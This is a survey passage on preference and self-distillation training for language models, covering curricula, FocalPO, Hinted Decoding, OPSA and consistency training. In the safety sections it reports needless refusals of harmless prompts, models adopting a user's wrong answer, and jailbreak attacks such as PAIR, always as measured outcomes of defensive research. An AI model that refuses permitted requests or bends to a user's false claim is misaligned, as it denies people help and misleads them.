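Wu and colleagues trained more than 25,000 image classifiers to find out when a curriculum helps. The training pool grew according to one of 180 schedules, and for each schedule they added images from easy to hard, from hard to easy, or in random order. The random order lets them separate the effect of a growing pool from the effect of difficulty.

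With a full training budget, the three orders did about equally well, and none was significantly better than ordinary shuffled training. Picking the best of 180 schedules will produce some improvement by chance, so one of the baselines was also the best of 180 averages from ordinary runs.

Easy-to-hard order did help when some of the labels were wrong or when training was short, at the equivalent of five passes or one pass through the data instead of the full 100. Both conditions are common in preference training, where many runs make a single pass over data with noisy labels. But these classifiers were trained from scratch, so the result may not carry over to a model that needs only a small adjustment.

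Filtering could also explain both exceptions. In a short run, images introduced late contribute to few updates or none. Wrongly labelled images tend to be among the hardest, so an easy-to-hard order delays them and reduces their influence.

Gao and colleagues made the most direct comparison for preference pairs. They trained four models on two datasets in three ways: on all the pairs in random order, on all the pairs from easy to hard, and on only the easy pairs in random order. The easy pairs worked about equally well sorted or shuffled, and the sorted runs got worse once they reached the hard pairs. Most of the benefit therefore came from leaving out the hard pairs.

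A small calculation shows why order can matter so little. Suppose a model takes one gradient step on each of two pairs, with gradients $g_1$ and $g_2$ and second-derivative matrices $H_1$ and $H_2$. The final parameters when pair 1 comes first, minus those when pair 2 comes first, are approximately

$$\eta^2\,(H_2\,g_1-H_1\,g_2).$$

The product $H_2g_1$ measures how much a step on pair 1 changes the gradient of pair 2. If neither step changes the other pair's gradient, the order makes no difference. With a learning rate of 0.25, the one-parameter preference learner from machine teaching goes from $w=0$ to $w=0.344$ when trained on a pair with $d=1$ and then one with $d=2$, and to $w=0.359$ when trained in the reverse order.

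Such differences can add up over thousands of steps, especially if training changes the model a lot. They should stay small if the model changes little or if the pairs teach unrelated things.

### Curricula over prompts and pairs

Curricula for preference data usually rank pairs by the gap between a judge's scores for the two responses. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* describes a version with four ranked responses to each prompt. The model first learns to prefer the best response to the worst, then to the third-best, and finally to the second-best. The comparisons get harder as training proceeds, but the curriculum treats all prompts as equally difficult.

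In *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) measure the difficulty of pairs by the judge gap and add a measure of prompt difficulty. They sample ten answers to each prompt and calculate each answer's perplexity, which is high when a separate language model assigns the text a low probability. They use the standard deviation of the ten values as the measure of the prompt's complexity. This correlated at 0.68 with people's ratings of 500 prompts, although a request for a poem could score high just because good poems differ so much.

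The two measures are almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.12 on UltraFeedback. Li and colleagues split each into three levels, which gives a grid of nine cells, and train on one cell at a time. Writing each cell as (prompt level, pair level), with 1 the easiest, the four fixed schedules are:

- **Prompt first:** (1,1), (1,2), (1,3), then the same pair levels for prompt levels 2 and 3.
- **Pair first:** (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), then the same prompt levels for pair levels 2 and 3.
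- **Diagonal, simpler prompts first:** (1,1), (1,2), (2,1), (1,3), (2,2), (3,1), (2,3), (3,2), (3,3).
- **Diagonal, clearer pairs first:** (1,1), (2,1), (1,2), (3,1), (2,2), (1,3), (3,2), (2,3), (3,3).

Each stage also includes pairs from the previous cell, equal to 20% of the current cell's size, to make the change between stages more gradual. Training resets the reference model to the current model whenever the two diverge too much.

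A self-paced variant chooses the cell where the loss on held-out pairs fell the most during the previous stage. The tie described above also affects this variant. There is no previous stage to use at the start, and resetting the reference model returns every loss to 0.693, so the losses before and after a stage are comparable only if both use the same reference model.

The table shows results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, averaged over five runs. The standard deviations are between 0.6 and 1.1 points.

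| Training | Arena-Hard win rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 28.4% | 22.1% |
| Ordinary DPO | 35.2% | 28.6% |
| Nine stages, pairs assigned at random | 34.5% | 27.8% |
| Ordered by prompt complexity only | 35.9% | 29.3% |
| Ordered by judge gap only | 38.5% | 32.1% |
| Prompt first | 39.2% | 33.0% |
| Pair first | 38.8% | 32.6% |
| Diagonal, simpler prompts first | 40.5% | 34.2% |
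| Diagonal, clearer pairs first | 41.2% | 35.1% |
| Self-paced | 41.8% | 35.6% |

The random stages are the most useful comparison because they use the same pairs, number of stages and resets. The best fixed order of cells raised the Arena-Hard win rate by 6.7 points over random stages. The results were similar for Qwen2.5-7B on OpenAssistant, a human-labelled dataset, where random stages gave 29.5% and the two diagonal schedules gave 36.2% and 35.8%. In 300 comparisons, people preferred answers from the best fixed schedule 58.3% of the time and answers from ordinary DPO 27.0% of the time.

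Ordering by prompt complexity alone improved very little on ordinary DPO. The self-paced variant beat the best fixed schedule by less than one standard deviation, and its choices closely followed that schedule. A developer who wants to try this method can start with the fixed diagonal order.

These results seem to conflict with the finding that sorted and shuffled easy pairs work equally well. The learning rate may explain part of the difference. Li and colleagues raise it over the first 10% of training, then lower it to zero along a cosine curve. If this schedule spans the whole run, the first three of nine equal stages get about 54% of the total learning rate, and the last three get about 7%. An easy-to-hard order would then give the hard pairs about an eighth of the influence of the easy ones, which is similar to partly filtering them out. Random stages don't control for this, because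 each contains the same mix of easy and hard pairs.

There is some evidence against this explanation. The advantage over ordinary DPO was 4.2 points on the easiest test cell and 12.8 on the hardest, which would be odd if the hard pairs had contributed almost nothing, although the easiest cell also leaves less room to improve. Researchers could help settle the matter by running the schedule backwards, keeping the learning rate constant, or training on shuffled pairs from the easy cells alone.

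The paper's explanation is less convincing than its results. It attributes part of the noise in DPO's gradient to close pairs, saying that their weights swing between 0 and 1 because their margins hover around zero, but a margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5. As evidence that the curriculum filters out noise, it reports that reversing 20% of the labels lowered the score on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored out of 10, by 0.30 with the curriculum and by 0.47 with ordinary DPO. But reversing a label doesn't change the size of the judge gap, so the curriculum could not have moved those pairs to a later stage.

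### FocalPO and the pairs a model ranks wrongly

A developer can also leave the order unchanged and adjust how much each pair counts as the model learns. Chen and colleagues found that DPO seldom corrects the pairs a model ranks wrongly, even though it gives those pairs the most weight. *FocalPO* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) builds on this finding by reducing that weight.

Let $p=\sigma(z)$, the model's probability for the labelled order. The two focal versions multiply the DPO loss, $-\log p$, by a factor:

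$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{focal}}=-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{FocalPO}}=-p^{\gamma}\log p .$$

The usual focal loss comes from object detection in images. Its factor is close to 0 for examples the model already gets right, so training concentrates on the hard ones. FocalPO reverses this, with a factor close to 0 when the model strongly favours the wrong response and close to 1 when it ranks the pair correctly. Liu, Yu and colleagues first tried changing $\gamma$ to $-\gamma$ in the focal loss, but this often made training fail numerically, so they used $p^\gamma$ as an approximation.

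Differentiating the FocalPO loss gives a gradient weight of

$$\sigma(-z)\;p^{\gamma}\,(1+\gamma\log p),$$

where DPO has just $\sigma(-z)$. The table compares the weights, with $\gamma=0.05$ for FocalPO and $\gamma=1$ for the usual focal loss, as in the paper's experiments.

| Margin $z$ | DPO | Usual focal loss | FocalPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −6 | 1.00 | 1.01 | 0.52 |
| −4 | 0.98 | 1.04 | 0.64 |
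| −2 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.71 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 |

The paper describes FocalPO's weight as highest for margins near zero, but at $\gamma=0.05$ the weight from its formula peaks at a margin of about −2.2, where the model gives the labelled order a probability of only about 10%. FocalPO therefore still gives more weight to pairs the model ranks moderately wrong than to pairs it ranks correctly, and mainly limits the influence of pairs it ranks badly wrong.

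FocalPO resembles self-paced learning in that both use the model's current loss to hold back examples that are too hard for now. Self-paced learning leaves an example out entirely while its loss is above a threshold, and raises that threshold until all examples are included. FocalPO instead uses a smooth factor, which returns towards 1 as the model gets better at a pair and $p$ rises. Because $\gamma$ is fixed, a pair the model never learns stays at a reduced weight. The smooth factor also avoids the deadlock at the first step, because every pair then has a weight of 0.47 rather than zero.

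On AlpacaEval 2, FocalPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-controlled win rate to 54.7%, compared with 48.2% for DPO. For a 7B Mistral model, the figures were 22.5% and 20.6%. The gains on Arena-Hard, 1.5 and 0.7 points, are within the noise of a 500-prompt test. On GSM8K math problems, the Llama model scored 72.6 after FocalPO and 75.4 after DPO.

For margins between −1 and 1, FocalPO's weights differ from DPO's by at most 13%. In the Mistral runs, where $\beta$ was 0.01, a margin of −1 means the chosen response has lost 100 units of log-probability relative to the rejected one, so most pairs were probably within that range. It is surprising that such a small change could add 6.5 points for Llama, and the result needs to be repeated with several random seeds.

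Liu, Yu and colleagues also tested the usual focal loss, which emphasizes the pairs the model gets wrong, and found that it did worse than DPO. This agrees with other evidence that hard pairs are harmful. But the two tests used very different strengths, with $\gamma=1$ for emphasizing wrong pairs and $\gamma=0.05$ for emphasizing correct ones, so they don't show how much the choice of which pairs to emphasize matters by itself.

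### When order should matter

Order matters most clearly when the model's progress changes the data. In *Just Say What You Want*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2024) had a 7B Mistral model write its own pairs by asking it for one response worth 10 out of 10 and another worth a lower score. They raised the lower score from 3 to 5 to 7 over three rounds, which narrowed the gap within each pair. (One passage in the paper gives the last score as 9.) The length-controlled win rate rose from 23.4% after the first round to 25.9% after the third. With the lower score fixed at 3, it ended at 23.7%.

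A model that has learned to avoid obviously bad answers probably gains little from seeing more of them. Still, Xu and colleagues did not try pairs with a narrow gap from the start or a gap that widened during training, so closer pairs might have worked just as well in any order.

Order should also matter when learning one skill makes it possible to learn another. *To Go Far, Go Together* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to adapt a model to users with different preferences, each represented by a reward model. When a user's reward is hard to optimize directly, its method first trains on other users' reward models, starting each stage from the previous checkpoint. Using the same intermediate reward models in random order gave uniformly worse results with the same training budget. In reinforcement learning, a model learns only from responses it samples, so an early stage can help by making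 the model more likely to sample responses that a later stage rewards. DPO on a fixed dataset depends less on this because the dataset supplies the responses.

When training is short, the order of the examples is hard to separate from their selection. If training stops after half the pairs, the model sees only the half that was sorted first.

For a fixed dataset and a full pass, filtering is the more likely explanation for a gain until a direct test shows otherwise. Such a test needs four runs with the same number of updates and a constant learning rate:

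1. All the pairs, shuffled.
2. All the pairs, from easy to hard.
3. All the pairs, from hard to easy.
4. Only the easy half, shuffled, for two passes.

If the easy half does best and the other three are close, the developer needs a filter and can ignore the order. If easy-to-hard training beats both the reverse order and the easy half, the order itself is helping.

Scoring the pairs takes the same work for a filter as for a curriculum, but a filter shortens the final run if the model makes only one pass over the remaining pairs. A curriculum keeps rare pairs, such as those that teach a model to refuse an unusual kind of dangerous request. That may be reason enough to choose a curriculum for safety data, provided the developer checks that the model doesn't get worse when it reaches the hard pairs.

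## Building examples when the model never produces the wanted behaviour

When none of a model's samples is good, the model learns little from a ranking of them. A good response has to come from a stronger model, a person, or the same model given an instruction that changes how it responds.

SFT on outside answers, the obvious remedy, can damage a model that already works well. In *Towards On-Policy SFT*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained three 7B models on DeepSeek-R1's verified solutions to mathematics problems. The base model's average score on three competition benchmarks rose from 22.1% to 23.9%, but Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's fell from 33.5% to 30.1%, and the score of a model already trained to reason at length fell from 43.6% to 39.4%. Since the solutions were correct, the harm probably came from how they were written.

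A developer can choose outside answers that resemble the model's own writing, have the model rewrite outside answers, or let the model answer unaided and correct its answer token by token. Nearly all the evidence for these remedies comes from imitation training, so applying it to preference pairs takes some extrapolation.

### Choosing the outside answer the model finds most likely

GRAPE, a method from Zhang, Dai and Peng (2025), in *The Best Instruction-Tuning Data are Those That Fit*, leaves the outside answers as they are and picks among them:

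1. Collect several good responses to each prompt from different models or existing datasets.
2. Calculate the probability that the target model, before training, assigns to each response.
3. Keep the most probable response and run ordinary SFT on it.

Scoring takes one forward pass per response and no extra training. In the main experiment, the pool held verified solutions to about 80,000 coding, mathematics and logic problems from the UltraInteract dataset, with roughly ten new responses per problem from six models. The table shows average scores on coding and mathematics benchmarks.

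| Target model | Original dataset | Llama-3.1-405B's responses only | Three times as many responses | GRAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32.7 | 32.7 | 32.7 | 36.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 | 38.8 | 31.7 | 41.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 20.3 | 18.9 | 19.0 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.1 | 42.9 | 39.4 | 56.7 |

Each model learned more from the responses that fitted it best than from those of the strongest model in the pool. The gain for Qwen is probably overstated. Its two scores on the TheoremQA benchmark after training on the original dataset are identical to those of Llama-3.2-3B, which looks like a copying error. Without that benchmark, GRAPE's lead over the original dataset shrinks from 11.6 points to 7.4.

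A second experiment used 350,000 prompts from the Tulu 3 and OLMo 2 collections. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 35.9 after training on the most probable response to each prompt, 32.8 on a random one and 30.8 on the least probable. (The paper labels the last run "Highest", but of the baselines it describes, only the lowest-probability one fits.) The three choices ranked in the same order for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. All the runs used the same prompts and the same number of responses, so the differences in score came from which responses were chosen.

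### Why the score needs a correction for length

The probability of a response is the product of its token probabilities. Each extra token multiplies it by a number below one, so a long response usually has a lower total however natural it is for the model. Averaging the log-probability over tokens removes this penalty:

$$\bar\ell(y) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t}).$$

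Here is an invented set of responses to one mathematics problem.

| Response | Tokens | Total log-probability | Average per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: final answer only | 10 | −15 | −1.5 |
| B: worked solution in the model's usual style | 150 | −60 | −0.4 |
| C: worked solution in an unfamiliar style | 150 | −180 | −1.2 |

Selecting by total log-probability gives A, which contains no reasoning to learn from, while selecting by average gives B. However, averaging can favour padded responses, because predictable tokens raise the average. If B gained 100 tokens of boilerplate with a log-probability of −0.1 each, its total would fall to −70 but its average would rise to −0.28. Comparing responses of similar length avoids both problems.

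Zhang, Dai and Peng define their score as the probability of the whole response, but their results don't suggest a bias towards short answers. On AlpacaEval 2, GRAPE's lead over random selection was larger in raw win rate than in length-controlled win rate for all three models, which usually means the answers got longer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also correct for the model's uncertainty. They score each token by its log-probability plus the entropy of the model's prediction at that point. A token with a probability of 0.05 has a log-probability of −3.0. If the model gave 20 names equal probability, the entropy is 3.0 and the score is 0. If the model gave another token 0.95, the entropy is 0.2 and the score is −2.8, which marks the token as foreign. The model's own samples score zero on average, whatever their length. However, a score near zero doesn't prove that the model wrote the text.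 If the model gives two words equal probability, a writer who always uses one of them also scores zero.

Choosing data for fit has limits. When Zhang, Dai and Peng trained Mistral-7B on solutions from an already fine-tuned copy of itself, it averaged 28.4, compared with 32.7 when trained on the original dataset. They attribute the drop to lost diversity. GRAPE also requires at least one good response in the pool that is reasonably likely under the model, and there may be none if the wanted behaviour is far from what the model usually produces.

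### Having the model rewrite the answer

If no outside answer suits the target model, the model can rewrite one in its own words. Yang and colleagues introduced this method in 2024 as self-distillation fine-tuning. The model receives the prompt and a reference answer, writes its own response, and then trains on that response with only the prompt as input.

The rewriting often fails on the hardest problems, where the model most needs help. In *Robust Reasoning via Dynamic Token Selection for Distribution-Aligned Self-Distillation*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct rewrite reference solutions to problems of five difficulty levels. Passages that were very unlikely under the unaided model, with a perplexity of at least 15, made up 12% of the text at the easiest level and 31% at the hardest. The model was copying the phrasing and steps of the reference solutions. Training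 on rewrites of the hardest problems lowered overall accuracy by 7%.

Some of those unlikely tokens are corrections the model needs, while others are only borrowed style. Hinted Decoding, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, tries to separate them during writing. At each token it combines two predictions from the same model, $p_I$ from a copy that sees the reference answer and $p_m$ from a copy that sees only the question:

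$$\log p = (1-\lambda)\log p_I + \lambda\log p_m + \text{constant}, \qquad \lambda=\min(1,\ \beta H_I).$$

$H_I$ is the entropy of the answer-aware copy's prediction, and $\beta$ is a setting of this method, unrelated to the $\beta$ in DPO. When $H_I$ is low, the next token probably matters for correctness, and the answer-aware copy's prediction determines the choice. When $H_I$ is high, several wordings would do, and the unaided copy's prediction takes over. The table shows the calculation for two tokens with $\beta=1$, assuming only two possible continuations for each.

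| Choice | Answer-aware copy | Unaided copy | $\lambda$ | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of "12" (the correct number) over "14" | 0.99 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| Probability of "So" over "Therefore" | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.67 | 0.21 |

The result keeps the reference's number and the model's preferred connective. Once the reasoning ends, the unaided copy writes the final answer on its own, so if the reasoning is wrong, the answer will usually be wrong too, and a check against the reference can remove the example.

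Zhang, Liu and colleagues first let the model try each problem once and used Hinted Decoding only on its failures. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

| Training | Competition mathematics | Other mathematics | General reasoning | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.5% | 52.3% | 61.8% | 0 |
| SFT on DeepSeek-R1's solutions | 30.1% | 48.3% | 59.9% | 33 |
| DPO on the model's own samples | 34.5% | 52.4% | 59.8% | 198 |
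| SFT with ordinary rewrites | 35.1% | 52.4% | 60.3% | 116 |
| SFT with Hinted Decoding | 36.6% | 53.4% | 60.3% | 140 |

Letting $\lambda$ vary was essential. With $\lambda$ fixed at 0.5, the competition score was 33.2%, slightly below the untrained model's. Leaving out the switch at the end of the reasoning gave a score of 35.2%.

With its DPO row, this is one of the few direct comparisons with preference training. For DPO, the model wrote 16 answers to each problem, and the researchers built pairs using the known answers and a judge model. If all 16 answers were wrong, they had no correct response to use as the chosen one, whereas Hinted Decoding could draw on the reference solution. DPO was slightly better on the "other mathematics" tests for the base model and the reasoning model. In its conference abstract, *Towards On-Policy SFT* describes the results as "on par with" DPO. Zhang, Liu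 and colleagues caution that their results concern tasks with objectively correct answers and don't show that the method can replace preference training.

According to Zhang, Wang and colleagues, Hinted Decoding still copies too much because the answer-aware copy can be confident about style as well as content. Their alternative uses the unaided copy at every token. From the six tokens that the answer-aware copy ranks highest, it takes the first to which the unaided copy gives a probability above 0.2. If there is none, it takes the top-ranked token, which preserves corrections the model would not make by itself. In their tests of three small models, this method outperformed both ordinary rewriting and Hinted Decoding.

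### Correcting the model's own attempts

Rewriting still produces a fixed text for the model to imitate. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, instead let the model answer without help and train it towards the probabilities it would have had with help. (They also call their method self-distillation fine-tuning, although it differs from the 2024 one.) Each step works as follows:

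1. The target model answers prompt $x$ unaided, giving a response $y$.
2. A copy of the model reads the same prompt with a demonstration $c$, an expert's response to that prompt, and an instruction to answer in its own way.
3. At each position in $y$, the copy gives its probabilities for the next token, but writes nothing.
4. Training moves the target model's probabilities at that position towards the copy's.

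The objective is

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid x,c,y_{<t})\big),$$

where $\bar\theta$ are the copy's parameters, a slowly moving average of the target model's. In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got the best results with the two distributions swapped inside the divergence.

Suppose the bullet-point model from the sky example starts 99.9% of its replies with a heading, but a copy given the Rayleigh sentence does so only 20% of the time. The largest correction then falls on the first token, where the unwanted behaviour begins. Later corrections may be small, because even the copy is likely to continue with bullet points after a heading.

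The method has a close mathematical link to DPO. DPO treats the log-ratio between the trained and the starting policy as a reward and infers it from preference pairs. Shenfeld and colleagues assume that the copy with the demonstration is already the policy that training should reach, so the reward is

$$r(y)=\log\pi(y\mid x,c)-\log\pi(y\mid x).$$

A response that the demonstration makes 20 times as likely has a reward of 3.0, and nobody has to label a rejected response. But the reward is equally high for anything else the demonstration encourages, so trained models sometimes began replies with phrases such as "Based on the text..." when there was no text. Leaving the first few tokens out of the loss suppressed this, but it would also remove the most useful correction in the bullet-point example.

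The assumption held up well in a test where Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had to choose the correct tool call. The model solved 42% of examples unaided and 100% with demonstrations. The researchers read 50 of the aided responses and found valid reasoning in all of them, so the model wasn't just copying. The model given demonstrations also diverged less from the original model than an SFT-trained model did (0.68 compared with 1.26).

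Shenfeld and colleagues also taught the model about natural disasters that happened after its training data ended. It answered 89% of questions fully correctly after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, it scored 98% after self-distillation and 80% after SFT. In another test, Olmo-3-7B-Think learned from medical answers that contained no reasoning. SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2% to 23.5% and shortened its responses by 29%, while self-distillation raised accuracy to 43.7% and shortened responses by 9%.

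Training on the aided copy's own responses worked less well than training on responses sampled from the unaided model, so the source of the responses mattered as well as the quality of the aided copy. The method took about 2.5 times the computation of SFT and four times the training time.

### A safety instruction instead of a demonstration

Safety training often has no reference answer to show the copy. OPSA, from *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), gives the copy an instruction instead. The instruction encourages refusal when a request is harmful and helpfulness when it is harmless. The target model does not see either instruction during training or afterwards.

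An instruction can only teach safety if it changes what the copy does. Fu and colleagues measure this before training with the teacher flip rate ("teacher" is their word for the copy):

$$\mathrm{TFR}(c)=\frac{\text{harmful requests answered unsafely without } c \text{ but safely with } c}{\text{all harmful requests}}.$$

If a model answers 400 of 500 harmful requests unsafely and an instruction makes 150 of those answers safe, the rate is 150 out of 500, or 30%. The highest possible rate for this model is 400 out of 500, or 80%. Other models may have a different maximum, so rates can be compared between instructions for the same model but not between models. Fu and colleagues tested 30 instructions and chose the one with the highest rate.

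They then trained three models with each of three instructions, whose flip rates ranged from 9% to 78%. In every model, a higher rate led to less harmful behaviour after training. Three points would fall in this order by chance one time in six, so the agreement across models is more persuasive than the correlation of −1.00 that the paper reports for each. The flip rate also doesn't cover harmless requests, so an instruction to refuse everything would score perfectly. A developer should also count the harmless requests that the model wrongly refuses.

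Fu and colleagues compared OPSA with ThinkSafe, which instructs the model to write refusals and then trains it on them with SFT. The safety score in the table combines harmful answers and needless refusals, and the reasoning score averages results on mathematics, science and coding tests.

| Model | Safety: before, ThinkSafe, OPSA | Reasoning: before, ThinkSafe, OPSA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 59.8, 82.7, 88.2 | 51.7, 44.3, 48.0 |
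| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4, 89.9, 92.9 | 71.4, 67.8, 72.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 83.3, 96.1, 96.4 | 84.0, 83.3, 86.6 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 55.8, 69.2, 78.1 | 61.2, 57.6, 60.9 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 67.0, 90.8, 93.1 | 73.0, 71.1, 71.8 |

Both methods use text from the target model, so Fu and colleagues attribute OPSA's advantage to correcting the model's current attempts. The difference between the copy and the original model was largest in the first ten tokens of a response and faded after about 30, whereas SFT spreads training over the whole text. But OPSA also used a carefully selected instruction. Giving ThinkSafe the same one would show how much of the gain came from the instruction.

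OPSA's gains against deliberate attacks were uneven. When an attacker forced the model to begin with an unsafe phrase, OPSA did better than ThinkSafe on all five models and cut successful attacks to zero on two. It did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five against PAIR, an attack that keeps revising its prompt based on the model's answers. OPSA can also increase needless refusals. In one test, Qwen3-1.7B refused 21% of harmless prompts after OPSA and 8% after ThinkSafe.

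### Training the model to ignore a misleading prompt

Some models behave well on a plain prompt and badly on a slightly altered one. On-Policy Consistency Training, from Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, uses the plain prompt as the help. The target model answers the altered prompt $\tilde x$, and a frozen copy scores each token of that answer as if it had followed the plain prompt $x$:

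$$\delta_t=\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid\tilde x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_{\text{copy}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Training lowers this difference on average. Suppose a user insists that the answer is C, and the model then picks C with probability 0.6 and the correct answer, D, with probability 0.4. The copy, which doesn't see the user's remark, gives C a probability of 0.05 and D 0.95. The difference in log probability is 2.5 for C and −0.9 for D, so training makes C less likely and D more likely.

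Across three models, the method reduced the average rate of adopting a user's wrong answer from 15.4% to 8.1%. SFT on the copy's answers to the plain questions reduced it to 11.2%.

For jailbreaks, prompts that disguise a harmful request, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues trained on only 100 requests. SFT and consistency training both blocked nearly all of a fixed set of new jailbreaks. Against an attacker trained on each defended model, consistency training blocked about 99%. For SFT, the paper's abstract reports 87% but its results section implies about 95%, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. The side effects differed more clearly. SFT on the jailbreak data cut gpt-oss-20b's scores to single digits on all three general benchmarks, while consistency training preserved much more of the model's ability.

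The same procedure can teach a model to mention a danger unprompted. The copy's prompt includes a fact, for example that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes, while the target model sees only a request for a toddler's snack recipe. On safety topics absent from the training data, the procedure beat SFT for two models and matched it for the third, but Llama-3.1-8B became more likely to refuse harmless requests.

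### Learning more or forgetting less

The studies above mostly report that self-distillation beats SFT on both the new task and the old ones. *Disentangling Self-Distillation* (Zuin, Huet and colleagues, 2026) found a trade-off in 1,200 training runs on two models and five tasks. Plain SFT on the reference answers produced the largest improvement at the new task in most cases. For the same amount of improvement, most versions of self-distillation preserved the model's scores on general benchmarks better than SFT did.

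Two of the tasks contradict what a model already knows. One is arithmetic in base nine, where 7 + 5 is written 13, and the other is navigation with the compass turned by 90 degrees. Both models started below 2% on the compass task, so they almost never produced the wanted behaviour. On these two tasks, the models learned much more when the aided copy wrote the training responses than when the unaided model did, with almost no change in retention. On ordinary tasks, it mattered less which of them wrote the responses. An unaided attempt at a contradictory task starts from the wrong rule, and helping the model halfway through may do little. Rewriting therefore seems better when the model's attempts are hopeless, and correcting its own attempts seems better when they are partly right.

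The speed at which the aided copy follows the target model affected learning on every task. Faster updates to the copy helped up to a point, which depended on the task and the model, and then hurt. This may explain why earlier studies disagreed about whether to freeze the copy. *iSDFT* (2026) points out that the method from Shenfeld and colleagues treats the aided copy as the complete solution, which favours learning over retention. *iSDFT* instead controls this trade-off by setting how much of the copy's information each update should take in.

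Another retest was less favourable to self-distillation. *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, An and colleagues, 2026) applied Shenfeld and colleagues' method to four models. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged 41.4% on four new tasks, compared with 70.5% after SFT and 48.0% before any training. Its general benchmark scores were unchanged after the tool-use task, but that retention means little when the model got worse at the task. A fall below the starting point suggests unsuitable settings, and the gap was only about two points for Qwen3-8B-Base. Zhu, An and colleagues conclude that the method suits domains where the model already has some ability. Their own version trains on the reference answer, with the aided copy's probabilities as targets at each token. Its average score beat SFT's for all four models, by 0.6 to 1.8 points, and it needs no sampling during training.

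Training on the model's own attempts does not guarantee better retention either. *MIXSD* (2026) taught models invented facts and tested them on mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Its method writes training text by taking each token at random from an aided or an unaided copy of the model. The table shows recall of the facts, followed by the average score on the general tests.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-8B |
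|---|---|---|
| None | 0%, 56.5% | 0%, 72.2% |
| SFT on the reference answers | 99%, 14.3% | 100%, 46.1% |
| Self-distillation on the model's own attempts | 99%, 5.1% | 99%, 61.8% |
| Aided copy writes every token | 96%, 8.6% | 100%, 66.7% |
| Half the tokens from each copy, on average | 97%, 40.3% | 97%, 72.4% |

For the smaller model, self-distillation caused even more forgetting than SFT. Mixing the two copies gave the best balance, but with 70% of tokens from the unaided copy, recall fell to 71% and 73%. A developer who needs the model to retain every fact or refusal it is taught may have to accept the loss of some other abilities, and can only judge that tradeoff by testing for them.

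### What help in the prompt cannot supply

A demonstration can contain a fact that the model has never seen, which is how Shenfeld and colleagues taught a model about new disasters, but the model must already have the skill to use that information. In their tests on science questions, self-distillation did worse than SFT with the 3B Qwen model, but four points better with the 7B model and seven points better with the 14B model. They also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that writes out its reasoning.

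A general instruction supplies even less. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues acknowledge that consistency training adds no new knowledge, and that its signal weakens if no prompt makes the copy behave correctly. Telling a model to warn about dangers won't help if it doesn't know a food is dangerous, although telling it that the food is dangerous might.

These methods also assume the reference is correct. If a demonstration contains a wrong answer, the aided copy will tend to make that answer more likely, and training will pass the error on to the model. Hinted Decoding can check final answers in mathematics, but many open-ended tasks have no such check. Shenfeld and colleagues leave learning from noisy demonstrations to future work.

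A quick test before training is to compare the model's success rate on the same prompts with and without help, as the teacher flip rate does for safety. If help makes little difference, the model has little to learn from self-distillation. If the success rate rises sharply, the developer should still read some responses, because a model that copies the reference would also pass the test.

### Turning the results into preference pairs

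None of these methods trains on preference pairs. GRAPE, rewriting and Hinted Decoding prepare text for SFT, while OPSA, consistency training and the method from Shenfeld and colleagues match probabilities. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues state that they did not compare their method with DPO, so the evidence doesn't show whether the method would do better than training on good preference data.

A developer could still use the same ingredients to build pairs:

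1. Sample several unaided answers. If some are good, rank them in the usual way.
2. If none is good, show the model a reference answer or instruction and sample again.
3. If an aided answer is good, make it the chosen response and an unaided failure the rejected one. Have a judge confirm the order, and train with the unaided prompt.
4. If the aided answers also fail, take both responses from outside. Among good candidates for the chosen response, prefer one with a high average log-probability per token under the target model.

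The target model wrote both responses in each pair from step 3, so they should differ less in style than a stronger model's answer and the target model's own. But the help can leave traces, such as a reference to an example, and DPO could train the model to produce those traces instead of the better behaviour. The linear-separability test described earlier would help detect such traces.

A rewrite can also be too similar to the failure. DPO is most likely to lower the probability of both responses when they differ by only a few words. If the model always fails, the rejected responses are effectively random samples from it, so DPO would at first do little more than imitate the aided answers. A developer should therefore run SFT on those answers as a baseline before adding the complexity of pairs.

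## Choosing a reward model that the model can learn from

When the target model writes its own responses, the reward model's scores determine which of them training will favour. Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of response pairs that it ranks in the right order. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that even a perfectly accurate reward model makes training slow if it gives nearly equal scores to the responses that the target model is likely to write.

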